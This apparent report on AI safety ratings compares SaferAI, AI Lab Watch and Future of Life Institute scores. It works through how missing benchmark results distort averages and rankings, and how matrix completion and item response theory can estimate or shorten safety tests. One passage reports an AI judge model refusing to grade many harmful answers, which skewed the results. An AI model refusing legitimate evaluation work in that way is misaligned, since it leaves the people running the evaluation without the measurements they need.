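SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have six companies in common, and their rankings of those companies correlate at 0.81, even though SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. Part of that gap arises because AI Lab Watch gives lower scores overall. It gave four of its seven companies 5% or less, while SaferAI's lowest score was 8%. The two percentages are also hard to compare directly because neither measures a probability or a quantity of safety. Stein-Perlman describes the AI Lab Watch scorecard's numbers and weights as "largely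 judgment calls". In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman also had reservations about the numbers, but kept them because they convey real information and there was no better substitute.

### Why agreement is weak evidence too

These raters have not worked independently, which makes their agreement less convincing. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks. For its existential safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research and adds newer papers and companies that AI Lab Watch didn't cover. SaferAI also cites AI Lab Watch for a point about the capabilities of xAI's Grok 4. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily miss it too, and both would mark the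 company down.

Even if raters didn't consult each other, a company that publicly exaggerated its precautions could mislead all of them, and their agreement would make the false claim look better supported.

Agreement within each group of graders is also unknown. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely its reviewers agree. A C for a domain could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. SaferAI's process doesn't produce a measure of agreement either. One researcher drafted the scores for three of the four groups of criteria, and another drafted the governance scores. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show whether a second team working independently would have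 reached similar ones.

SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 of its scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. For assessing a single company, this is probably more useful than an agreement statistic.

### Should the ratings be averaged?

If raters disagree mostly because of error, averaging their ratings should help, because their mistakes will partly cancel out. The ESG study offers some support for this. The agencies' scores correlated on average at only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but their overall environmental scores correlated at 0.53. Some of the disagreement therefore cancelled out when the agencies combined narrow scores into broader ones, as it would if each score were a noisy measurement of the same underlying quality. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain a real signal despite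 the noise, especially about stock returns.

But averaging reduces only the errors that raters don't share. If k raters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at r, their average is as precise as one from k / (1 + (k - 1)r) independent raters. With three raters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 raters, and adding more of the same kind could never bring it above two. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety raters, but their shared evidence suggests that it is well above zero. Berg and colleagues give a similar warning about ESG ratings, whose errors aren't random because of the halo effect.

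Stelling and colleagues take the other view, that the raters are answering different questions. They describe their ratings and the broader ones as complementary because each measures a different aspect of safety practice. On this view, an average would be misleading even if every rater were perfectly accurate. Averaging Meta's two scores gives 13%, which describes neither how much its framework commits it to nor how much safety work it does. The average would also hide the fact that Meta does better on written commitments than on the practices AI Lab Watch looks for.

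For credit ratings, anyone can settle such disputes over time by checking which agency better predicted defaults. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), a later summary of the ESG work, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome like default. AI safety ratings don't have one either, since severe accidents are rare and a company may avoid one through luck.

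The second view better fits the gap between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, because most of that gap comes from differences in what each rater counts. SaferAI's score is more useful for learning what Meta has promised, and AI Lab Watch's for learning what it had done by mid-2025. These differences also make one rater's score a poor substitute for another's missing score. Averaging makes more sense when two raters grade the same version of a framework on the same criteria, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute nearly do. Even then, an average would mix legitimate differences in weighting with misreadings that someone could correct by checking the text.

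Researchers also disagree about whether raters should adopt a common standard. Smith and colleagues want one for advertising, with shared categories and more transparent ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate. In a later summary, Berg instead favours standardising what firms disclose. Standardising disclosure seems the better place to start for AI companies. If every developer reported the same facts in the same form, raters would have less reason to disagree about what a company does, and could still differ openly about which practices matter most.

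## How should a missing test result count in an average?

Raters rely partly on benchmark averages, and anyone calculating an average has to decide how to treat missing results. Even leaving a result out assumes something about what it would have been. Two entries in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report show how much this can matter. The recalculations below are this report's own, based on the individual scores the institute published.

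### Qwen's missing red-teaming score

The Center for AI Safety runs six tests of risky behaviour for its dashboard. It averages the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The newsletter gives no rule for missing results. In the center's table, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview has no score for Agent Red Teaming, which measures how easily attackers can make an AI agent misbehave.

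Qwen's other five scores (99.5, 66.3, 38.5, 60.1 and 17.2) add up to 281.6, and dividing by five gives the published average of 56.32. Leaving out the sixth test has the same effect as assuming Qwen would have scored 56.32 on it.

That assumption is probably generous. The other seven models averaged 71.7 on Agent Red Teaming but only 48.4 on the remaining tests. Their overall averages include a test on which most models do badly, and Qwen's doesn't. If x is the missing score, Qwen's average over all six tests is (281.6 + x) / 6, which gives these results:

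| Treatment | Score used for the missing test | Qwen's average | Place among eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the test out for Qwen only | 56.3, in effect | 56.3 | 5th |
| Use the mean of the other seven models | 71.7 | 58.9 | 6th |
| Assume the best possible score | 0 | 46.9 | 3rd |
| Assume the worst possible score | 100 | 63.6 | 7th |
| Leave the test out for every model | None | 56.3 | 7th |

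If the mean is filled in, Qwen drops below Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 57.7. Qwen keeps fifth place only if its missing score is between about 45.5 and 64.5, and none of the other seven models scored in that range on that test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better, at 41.5 and 44.5, and the other five scored between 68 and 91. Third place is very unlikely, because Qwen would need a score below 0.8.

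The reason for the gap is unknown. The Center for AI Safety tests the models itself, so Alibaba probably didn't withhold the result.

### Gemini's zero

Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.75 on four of them, and 0.00 on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. Its published average is 0.87, which matches the mean of the other four scores. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from a tie for fourth place with xAI's model to seventh of eight, just ahead of Mistral's.

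*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the overall score as the mean of all the benchmark scores and mentions no exception for a failed test. Neither this description nor the institute's report explains Gemini's 0.00 on BBQ or its average of 0.87. Someone may have left the zero out of the average on purpose. The 0.00 may also be a mistake in the table, since a real BBQ score between about 0.84 and 0.88 would give the same average.

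The zero is far below what guessing would produce, so it is very unlikely to be a true measure of bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 in an earlier table from the Future of Life Institute (2025). If Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same, its average would be 0.89.

Mistral's model also scored well below chance on BBQ, at 0.14, but its published average of 0.67 includes that score. Leaving it out would raise Mistral's average to about 0.81, level with Z.ai's. The low score might be genuine, but the table gives no reason for treating Mistral's model differently from Gemini. A fault that spoiled only some answers would be harder to spot. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.63 and DeepSeek's V4 scored 0.49, while earlier models from the same companies scored 0.94 and 0.97. Those drops could be real or could have the same cause as Gemini's zero.

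Checking the individual answers might settle the question. The *BBQ* page from the Stanford AIMS lab gives results for 81 models on 999 questions, taken from a HELM Safety release. It distinguishes incorrect answers from unobserved ones, which an average can't do. Outsiders can also rerun the test by following HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, and BBQ doesn't need an AI judge to score the answers. They may have to rerun it, because HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards from 1 June 2026, the day after the institute retrieved its figures.

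### Leaving the result out

Leaving a missing result out of the average is easy, and it works well when the missing test is about as hard for the model as the others. If the tests differ in difficulty, the average can be badly misleading, even if nobody withheld anything.

It also rewards developers for withholding bad results, because removing any score worse than a developer's average improves that average. If Qwen's worst score, 99.5 in virology, had also been missing, its average over the remaining four tests would have been 45.5, enough for third place.

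The same problem can arise within a single test. Kaiyom and colleagues tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge another model's answers to dangerous requests, but it failed to grade 27% of the answers. It often refused when an answer was harmful, so an average of the graded answers would probably make the tested model look too safe. They switched to different judges, one of which graded every answer in that comparison. When possible, fixing the cause of a gap is better than any method of filling it.

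Dropping the test for every model makes the comparison fair. On the five tests that all eight models took, Qwen comes seventh, behind DeepSeek and Google DeepMind. But the dashboard would no longer cover attacks on AI agents, and xAI would move ahead of OpenAI because xAI did badly on the dropped test. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, warn that discarding models or tests with missing results can bias a ranking.

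### Counting it as zero

Code can count a missing result as zero without anyone having decided that it should. In *Nan is not captured properly*, a user called sieu-n proposed a fix to the code behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. Without the fix, about 40 of 2,000 models would have had their successful results added up and divided by all four tests. A model with 60 on three tests and no result on the fourth would get an average of 45.

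Counting a missing result as zero treats it as total failure when higher scores are better. That may be reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether a model can complete a task at all. It is a poor assumption for Gemini's bias score, because an unreadable answer isn't evidence of prejudice. When lower scores are better, the same rule gives a model a perfect result. Applying it to both of the institute's tables would penalise Gemini and reward Qwen.

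Counting a missing result as zero discourages developers from withholding scores on a scale where higher is better, since no published score could be worse. But it also penalises them for tests that nobody ran or that broke through no fault of their own.

### Filling in the mean

Mean imputation replaces a missing score with the average of the other models' scores on the same test. Unlike omission, it accounts for the test's difficulty, but it assumes that the model is typical. Qwen did worse than the other models on the remaining five tests, averaging 56.3 against their 48.4 (higher is worse), so the imputed score of 71.7 may still be too generous. An evaluator could use the scores on those five tests to make a better prediction.

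If developers withhold bad results, the published mean is too favourable, and so is every value based on it. A developer with a worse-than-average result would gain by keeping it private. On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, filling in the average of the other eight models would give Meta's untested model 52.8 and put it fourth of nine, ahead of five tested models. Marking the result "Not available", as the institute does, is much better.

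Even when nobody is hiding results, mean imputation makes the data look more certain than they are. Readers can't tell a filled-in 71.7 from a measured one, and filling every gap with the same average makes models look more alike.

Himmi and colleagues use rankings instead of scores. If seven models have results on a test, an eighth could fit into any of eight places in the ranking. Their method treats all eight places as equally likely, averages each model's rank across them, and adds up these averages across tests. Applied to the Center for AI Safety's six tests, it puts Qwen sixth. The method avoids choosing a score for Qwen and prevents one test with widely spread scores from dominating. But it assumes that a missing result is equally likely to be good or bad, so it would favour a developer that withheld a bad one.

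### Best and worst cases

An evaluator can bound the effect of a missing result by calculating the average twice, once with the best possible score in its place and once with the worst. If each test has equal weight, the two averages differ by the share of tests missing multiplied by the range of the scale. For Qwen, that is one sixth of 100, or 16.7 points.

Bounds require only that the scale has fixed ends and the other scores are right, so they still hold when developers withhold bad results. They can also settle some comparisons. Qwen does better than Mistral's model and worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whatever its missing score is. Its rank relative to the other four models depends on that score.

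Wide bounds are often too vague to be useful, and for a model with no results they cover the whole scale. Further assumptions can narrow them, and readers can decide which assumption they believe. If Qwen's missing score is between the best and worst scores of the other seven models, its average is between 53.9 and 62.1, and Qwen could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh. If someone withheld the score because it was worse than the other models' mean, the average is between 58.9 and 63.6, and Qwen ranks sixth or seventh.

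Publishing only the worst case penalizes the developer for a missing result rather than estimating it. A rater might do this to encourage disclosure, but should say so. The best case can't correct for selective withholding, because it gives the developer full credit for the missing result.

### Several plausible values

Multiple imputation fills in the missing result several times with different plausible values, calculates the average each time, and reports the spread. The values normally come from a statistical model of the available data, with some random variation to reflect the uncertainty.

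A simple version for Qwen replaces its missing Agent Red Teaming score with each of the other seven models' scores in turn. The seven averages range from 53.9 to 62.1, with a mean of 58.9. Qwen ranks fourth twice, sixth twice and seventh three times, but never fifth, its rank when the missing test is left out.

Donald Rubin, the statistician who developed multiple imputation, gave a formula for combining the results:

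total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of fills, W is the average uncertainty within each completed set of data, and B is the variance between the results. The 1/m term accounts for the limited number of fills. For Qwen, m is 7 and B is about 12.8. The institute's table gives no margins of error, so W has to be set to zero. The total variance is then about 14.6, and its square root, the standard error, is 3.8 points. This standard error is probably too low because it ignores any error in the five measured scores and relies on only seven models.

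This method gives the same mean as mean imputation because both use the same seven scores. Its advantage is that it also gives a standard error, which is too large to separate Qwen's 58.9 from Gemini's 57.7 or the 60.2 of DeepSeek's model.

Multiple imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random, meaning that the available data account for any link between a score and its chance of being missing. If developers withhold bad results, all the fills may be too favourable, and a narrow spread will make the wrong answer look reliable. An evaluator can make the fills progressively worse to find how bad the missing score would have to be to change the ranking, although this doesn't reveal the true score. Each extra 10 points on the missing test, where higher is worse, adds 1.7 to Qwen's average. Qwen falls behind Gemini once the missing score passes 64.5, and behind DeepSeek's model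 once it passes 79.8.

### What a published table should disclose

For a table with only one or two gaps, the measured scores and the bounds are probably enough. Multiple imputation becomes more useful when there are many gaps and enough complete results to build a reasonable model. In either case, readers need to know:

- which results are missing, and whether the test was never run, failed, or produced a result that someone withheld, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer
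- how many tests each average includes, and what rule the publisher used for the missing ones
- which values are estimates, and how they were made
- how far the average and the ranking could move under other reasonable treatments.

The publisher should also print every individual score and flag any below chance. The institute prints the scores, so readers can find these problems themselves. But it reports Qwen's average to two decimal places without noting beside it that the average covers five tests instead of six. A short note would be enough: "Five of six tests; Agent Red Teaming missing, reason unknown. Possible range 46.9 to 63.6."

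Some publishers already show the uncertainty in their scores and mark missing results. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a 90% interval beside each score on its index of AI capabilities, such as 133.0 to 138.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini, which scores 136.6. The comparison table in Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* marks missing benchmark results as "n/a" while giving each model an overall score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for similar practices, including better probabilistic metrics and a clearer account of what benchmarks can't measure.

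## Can a missing score be predicted from a model's other scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Qwen's five known scores should help predict its missing red-teaming score. Matrix completion uses such patterns to fill all the gaps in a table at once.

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most of its cells are empty. Matrix completion assumes that a few latent factors, which are unobserved traits inferred from the pattern of scores, explain most of the differences between the known scores. With one factor, each model gets a number for how much of the trait it has, each benchmark gets a number for how much the trait affects its scores, and the predicted score is the product of the two. With two factors, the predicted score is the sum of two such products. The number of factors is called the rank. A program searches for the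 numbers that best reproduce the known scores, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

A few factors can be enough to predict missing scores because they take far fewer numbers to describe than the table has cells. A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, but two factors take only 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers, which a program can estimate from a couple of thousand known scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical methods assume that a few factors are enough and that the gaps are random. Safety data may break both assumptions.

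### BenchPress, step by step

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a matrix completion program for AI benchmarks. A small invented table shows how it works, where the goal is to predict model D's score on Coding 2.

| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| B | 27 | 12 | 27 | 50 |
| C | 27 | 12 | 73 | 88 |
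| D | 73 | ? | 27 | missing |
| E | missing | 50 | missing | 50 |

BenchPress first applies the logit transform, which turns a percentage score s into ln(s / (100 - s)). Scores of 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 become about -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. The transform stretches both ends of the scale, where scores bunch together. A rise from 98 to 99 counts for about 18 times as much as a rise from 50 to 51, which makes sense because going from 98 to 99 halves the number of mistakes.

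The second step standardises each benchmark, by subtracting the average of its known values and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts hard and easy tests on the same scale. The known values for Coding 2 are 0, -2, -2 and 0, with an average of -1 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1, -1, -1 and 1. The whole table becomes:

| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Model's average |
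|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| C | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | ? | -1 | missing | 0 |
| E | missing | 1 | missing | -1 | 0 |

BenchPress then predicts each standardised score with this formula:

prediction = g + (m - g) + (b - g) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here g is the average of all the known values, m is the model's average and b is the benchmark's average. The differences m - g and b - g are the model and benchmark offsets. Standardising has already made g and b zero, so a benchmark's difficulty only affects the prediction at the last step. D's average is also 0, so if BenchPress stopped here, it would predict that D gets the average score on Coding 2, which is 27.

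The last two terms are the rank-2 correction, which accounts for patterns that the averages leave out. The u values belong to the model and the v values to the benchmark. One factor is enough in the example, where C is better at maths than coding, and D and E are better at coding than maths. If v is 1 for the coding tests and -1 for the maths tests, then u is -1 for C, 1 for D and E, and 0 for A and B. The correction for D on Coding 2 is therefore 1 × 1 = 1, and the full prediction is also 1.

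Finally, BenchPress reverses the first two steps. It multiplies 1 by the standard deviation of 1 and adds the average of -1 to get 0, which is the logit of 50. So the predicted score is 50, the same as the score of E, the model D most resembles.

In a real table, no set of factors fits perfectly. BenchPress chooses the u and v values that minimise the squared errors on the known cells plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared u and v values. The penalty prevents overfitting to a few scores, and would lower the prediction in the example from 50 to about 49. The program uses alternating least squares, which solves for u with v fixed, then for v with u fixed, and repeats.

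### How accurate is it?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. As of May 2026, their table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the smaller table.

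Predictions using two factors had the lowest error on scores the researchers had hidden. The first factor is roughly general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition maths and web search. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explain more than 90% of the variation. That figure is less impressive because one of those parts has only six models, so five factors would be enough to explain all of its variation.

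Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by repeatedly hiding half of each model's known scores and having it predict them. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with an error of about 10 points when they used each benchmark's average instead. Some of the 4.6 points is probably noise in the published scores. The researchers note that rerunning a test can move a score by one to three points, and that using different testing software can move it by more than five. The table mixes developers' own results with those of third parties, so BenchPress predicts the score someone would be likely to report, which may differ from what a careful retest would find.

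The filter made little difference to the error, which was 4.9 points without it. The error was 4.4 points on a larger version of the table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

The predictions also put most pairs of models in the right order. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs that weren't tied, it was correct 83.8% of the time.

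### Newly released models

A more realistic test is to predict the scores of a model that has just come out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, using only models released earlier as training data. They used a few of each new model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. Once ten of them are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors, which explains why it was only 0.5 points. The problem is smaller for models with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79, and its median error with ten revealed was 5.7 points. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 67 and 65 scores, it was 4.2.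 Four to six points is probably a better estimate of the error an evaluator with ten known scores should expect.

The paper also reports that a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks can predict its other scores to within 3.93 points. This result has the same issue, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the table they tested them on. The error might be larger for a different set of models.

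### Can a language model do it instead?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict each hidden score, given the tested model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models.

| Predictor | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with the names of models and benchmarks | 3.50 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.5, without names | 4.70 |

GPT-5.5 beat BenchPress only when it was told which models and benchmarks the scores belonged to. It may have used general knowledge, such as a developer's reputation for strong coding models, which would also help predict a score that nobody has measured. But it may have reproduced some of the hidden scores from its training data, which is impossible for a score that was never measured. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so 3.50 is probably too optimistic for scores that are actually missing.

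### How wide are the margins of error?

A median error gives little idea of how bad the worst predictions are. For that, an evaluator needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true score a stated share of the time.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second, smaller model to estimate how far off each prediction was likely to be, based on how much other prediction methods disagreed about the score and how much data the table held on similar models and benchmarks. They then used conformal prediction, comparing these estimates with the actual errors on other hidden scores and scaling the estimates until the resulting intervals covered 90% of the true values.

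The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 70 would have a range of roughly 56 to 84. That is precise enough to tell a very good model from a very bad one, but most safety decisions depend on smaller differences. The intervals are also wider for benchmarks with little data. In a separate test, 80% intervals were typically 32 points wide when BenchPress had five models' scores on the benchmark, and 23 points wide when it had 20.

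Some predictions are much more accurate than others, and the second model is fairly good at identifying the accurate ones. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. These tended to be for benchmarks and models that had many scores and closely resembled another benchmark or model in the table.

The researchers could check the 90% figure only on published scores, so it may be much too high for bad results that developers withheld.

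### Safety scores are harder

Almost all of the 133 benchmarks measure capabilities. A few cover hallucination and truthfulness, but only one is labelled a safety benchmark, the "Safety" score from the OLMES collection. It is among the five benchmarks with the weakest link to general capability.

Safety also has no closely correlated benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers found the other benchmark that correlated with it best. The typical correlation was 0.97. For Safety, the best match was HumanEval, a programming test, with a correlation of 0.62, the lowest in the table. HumanEval therefore explains only about 39% of the variation in Safety scores.

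Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't state BenchPress's own error on this benchmark. The nearest figure is the error when predicting Safety from HumanEval alone, which was 5.81 points, close to BenchPress's usual 4.6. The researchers measured the 5.81-point error on the same models they used to fit the relationship, so the error on a new model would probably be larger. Whether 5.81 points is a small error also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If most of them score between 80 and 90, it would be too large to rank them.

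One benchmark isn't enough to show how predictable safety scores are in general. The link may be weak because a developer can train two equally capable models to respond very differently to a dangerous request, and their maths scores won't show that difference. Adding more safety benchmarks to the table might help if models that refuse dangerous requests on one test also tend to refuse them on another. But safety results are scarce, as the gaps in the AI Index showed, and BenchPress does worse on benchmarks with few scores.

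### Models stronger than any seen before

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that prediction is least reliable for new models at the frontier. Those are also the models for which predicted scores would be most useful, because they are expensive to test and may carry new risks.

"How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark" studied a slightly different problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. One method was a form of matrix completion.

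When models were split at random into one group for fitting the predictor and another for testing it, a very simple method was hard to outperform. It samples questions at random, then uses regression to predict a model's full score from its answers to those questions. Its average error was 37% lower than that of using the model's average on the sampled questions as the estimate.

The researchers then fitted the methods on weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. Most methods no longer beat the simple average. In one example, they fitted the regression only on image-recognition models with less than 80% accuracy. It still worked well for similar models, but did much worse for models above 80%. The regression had learned which questions separate weak models from each other, and those questions may not separate strong ones.

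One method did keep its advantage. It corrects predictions from other models using the new model's actual answers, but its gains were modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the other models by more.

BenchPress faces a similar risk, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. The evidence from Zeng and Papailiopoulos is mixed. In their table, higher-scoring models are easier to predict, and predictions for 27 new releases were fairly accurate once five scores were known. But many of those releases weren't stronger than every earlier model. With one known score, the error was 14.0 points for GPT-5 and only 4.3 for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. Predictions for the newest models were also worse when BenchPress was trained only on the oldest ones. The researchers accept that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model that has no close match in the table, and that another method, based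 on scaling laws, suits predicting a stronger model from weaker ones.

### Adding a guarantee

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, deal with unreliable predictions by measuring how wrong they are. The method, which came out in July 2026, works on individual prompts instead of whole benchmarks. An evaluator runs the new model on a random sample of the prompts, and matrix completion predicts its results on all of them, using other models' past results. The estimate is then:

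average prediction on all prompts + average of (actual result - prediction) on the sampled prompts

Say a test has 1,000 prompts and the evaluator runs 100 of them. The predictions average 80 over the full test. On the 100 sampled prompts they average 79, but the model scores 74. The predictions are 5 points too high there, so the corrected estimate is 80 - 5 = 75. To keep the comparison fair, the program makes each of the 100 predictions without seeing the model's result on that prompt.

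The correction removes the bias from predictions that are consistently too high or too low, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Good predictions reduce the margin of error because the model's results differ from them by a fairly steady amount. Evaluators can use the same kind of correction when an AI judge labels outputs and people check a sample.

Fisch and colleagues tried this on five collections covering general instructions, multiple-choice knowledge, sourced answers, translation and software repair. When they ran only a small share of the prompts, using the predictions narrowed the margins of error by more than 20% on average, and by over 30% on the collection that improved most. The 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Uncorrected predictions didn't achieve this coverage, and sometimes gave a larger error than using no predictions.

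None of the five is a safety test, but the guarantee holds for any subject if the random sample of prompts is reasonably large. Fisch and colleagues' method can therefore reduce the cost of a safety test, but it can't supply a score for a model nobody has tested. The guarantee also fails if a developer chooses which results to share.

### When there are few models

Most safety comparisons cover far fewer models than BenchPress's table. The Future of Life Institute's tables, for instance, have results for eight models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test that is closer to this situation.

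The method uses the text of models' saved answers as well as their scores. A language model first turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The program then compares the models' answers, giving more weight to answers to similar questions, so it can compare two models even if they answered none of the same questions. From these comparisons, it builds a kind of map on which models that answer alike are close together. To predict a model's missing score on an evaluation, the program averages the scores of the five nearest models that have a score on it.

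The researchers compared it with a low-rank method like BenchPress on 18 maths, translation, medical and legal tasks from Stanford's HELM. The table gives the average error in points out of 100. About half of the model-and-task pairs had a score in the first two rows, and only a fifth did in the last.

| Models in the table | Low-rank completion | Using saved answers |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
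| 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 10, with fewer known scores | 20.8 | 17.1 |

Saved answers help most when there is little other data, but the errors are still large. With ten models, even the better method is off by 12 points on average. These errors aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's 4.6, because they are means instead of medians and the researchers made each prediction without other models from the same developer. They are probably a better guide to the errors to expect from a small table of safety scores, though the tasks are again mostly capability tests.

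Helm and colleagues created the gaps by removing results at random. They point out that real gaps aren't random, because whether someone has tested a model on a benchmark depends on the model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do.

The October 2026 paper by Saha and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables with many patterns of gaps, including some in which whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. They compared it with SoftImpute, a standard low-rank method, on 12 ordinary datasets on subjects such as wine quality and house prices. Errors are in standard deviations, so an error of 1 is about as large as the normal spread of the data.

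| What the gaps depend on | SoftImpute | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Other columns | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The missing value itself | 2.19 | 1.54 |

Training on realistic gaps helped, but MatrixFormer's error still more than doubled when the gaps depended on the missing values. MatrixFormer did better than a simpler method on two collections of AI benchmark scores and worse on two others.

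### Which missing safety scores can be filled?

The answer depends on what the test measures and why the score is missing.

| Missing value | Can it be predicted? |
|---|---|
| A test that someone ran on a random part of the prompts | Yes, with a valid margin of error |
| A test of dangerous knowledge or skill, for a model with many known scores and similar peers | Roughly, if the test tracks general capability |
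| A test of refusals, honesty or resistance to attack | Not reliably on present evidence |
| Any test, for a model much stronger than earlier ones | Not reliably |
| A score the developer withheld because it was bad | No, the prediction will probably be too favourable |
| A test that nobody has run on any model | No, there is nothing to learn from |

The second row is an inference, since none of these studies predicted scores on tests of biological or chemical weapons knowledge. Hard virology questions probably require much the same abilities as other hard science questions, so the general factor should help predict these scores. But a 27-point interval would rarely be narrow enough to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

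Neither of the gaps this report has followed in the Future of Life Institute's tables is a good candidate for this kind of prediction. Only seven models there have an Agent Red Teaming score, and BenchPress requires eight. Resistance to attack may also have little to do with general capability. BenchPress can predict missing maths or coding scores for Meta's Muse Spark, which is in its table, but the table includes none of the institute's four safety collections. Even if someone added them, Muse Spark has no average score in any of the four, so the prediction would rest almost entirely on its capability scores.

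Predicting a safety score also assumes that the model follows the pattern set by other models, which is often what evaluators run the test to check. If a developer's new training method made a model unusually willing to help with cyberattacks, its predicted score would still look normal, and evaluators wouldn't see the problem until they ran the test.

Predictions are more useful for deciding what to test first. An evaluator with a limited budget could start with the tests where the predicted result is worrying or the prediction interval is wide. A large gap between the predicted and measured scores would be worth investigating, since it could mean a broken test, an error in the published data or a model that really does differ from the others.

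## Can a few questions stand in for a full set of safety tests?

Evaluators can estimate a missing score by running a small, carefully chosen set of questions from the safety test, instead of predicting it from the model's other results. Many methods for choosing the questions come from item response theory, a set of statistical models developed for human tests and used in admission exams such as the GRE and GMAT.

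### Difficulty and discrimination

An ordinary benchmark score counts every question equally. Item response theory gives each question two numbers. Its difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. Each model gets one number, θ (theta), for its level of the trait. Researchers call θ an ability, though on a safety test a pass usually means refusing a harmful request. The two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model passes a question:

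P = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here are the results for four invented questions and two models, one average (θ = 0) and one a standard deviation above average (θ = 1):

| Question | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Average model passes | Better model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | -1 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 12% | 50% |
| Vague | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |

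The medium and vague questions are equally difficult, but the vague one barely separates the two models. Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance, so a program takes a table of passes and fails for many models and searches for the values that make those results most likely.

A question's information, a²P(1 - P), measures how much it helps to estimate a model's θ. For the average model, the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for the medium question, about 0.42 each for the easy and hard ones, and 0.06 for the vague one, so it would take 16 vague questions to match one medium question. Adding up information this way assumes the questions have nothing in common except the trait. Real questions overlap, so *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post about benchmark size, discounts the total as a test gets longer.

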